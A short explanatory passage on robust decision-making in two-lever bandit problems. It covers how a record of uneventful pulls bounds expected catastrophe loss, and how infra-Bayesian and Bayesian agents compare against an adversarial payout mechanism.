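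A smaller risk might remain. At a p of 0.10, n uneventful pulls rule out any chance of catastrophe above about 1.6/n per pull, so the expected loss per pull is at most about 1,600/n. After roughly 4,000 pulls this falls below 0.4, the better lever's advantage, and the agent can safely prefer that lever even in the worst case. The record limits the expected loss only because the agent knows that a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000. If the size of that loss were unknown, as with the photographs, no number of uneventful pulls would be enough. Collecting the record is also dangerous, so it would have to come from a simulation or from other agents' experience.

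The test works only if the environment stays the same. In another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism sets new payout probabilities each round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, and ignores any run of good results from the first. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would make the same choice; the Bayesian agents that did worse had priors concentrated on a single corner of the ranges. Past rounds are no evidence about the next one, so a longer record could not narrow the ranges. The agent has to get them from some other knowledge of the mechanism.
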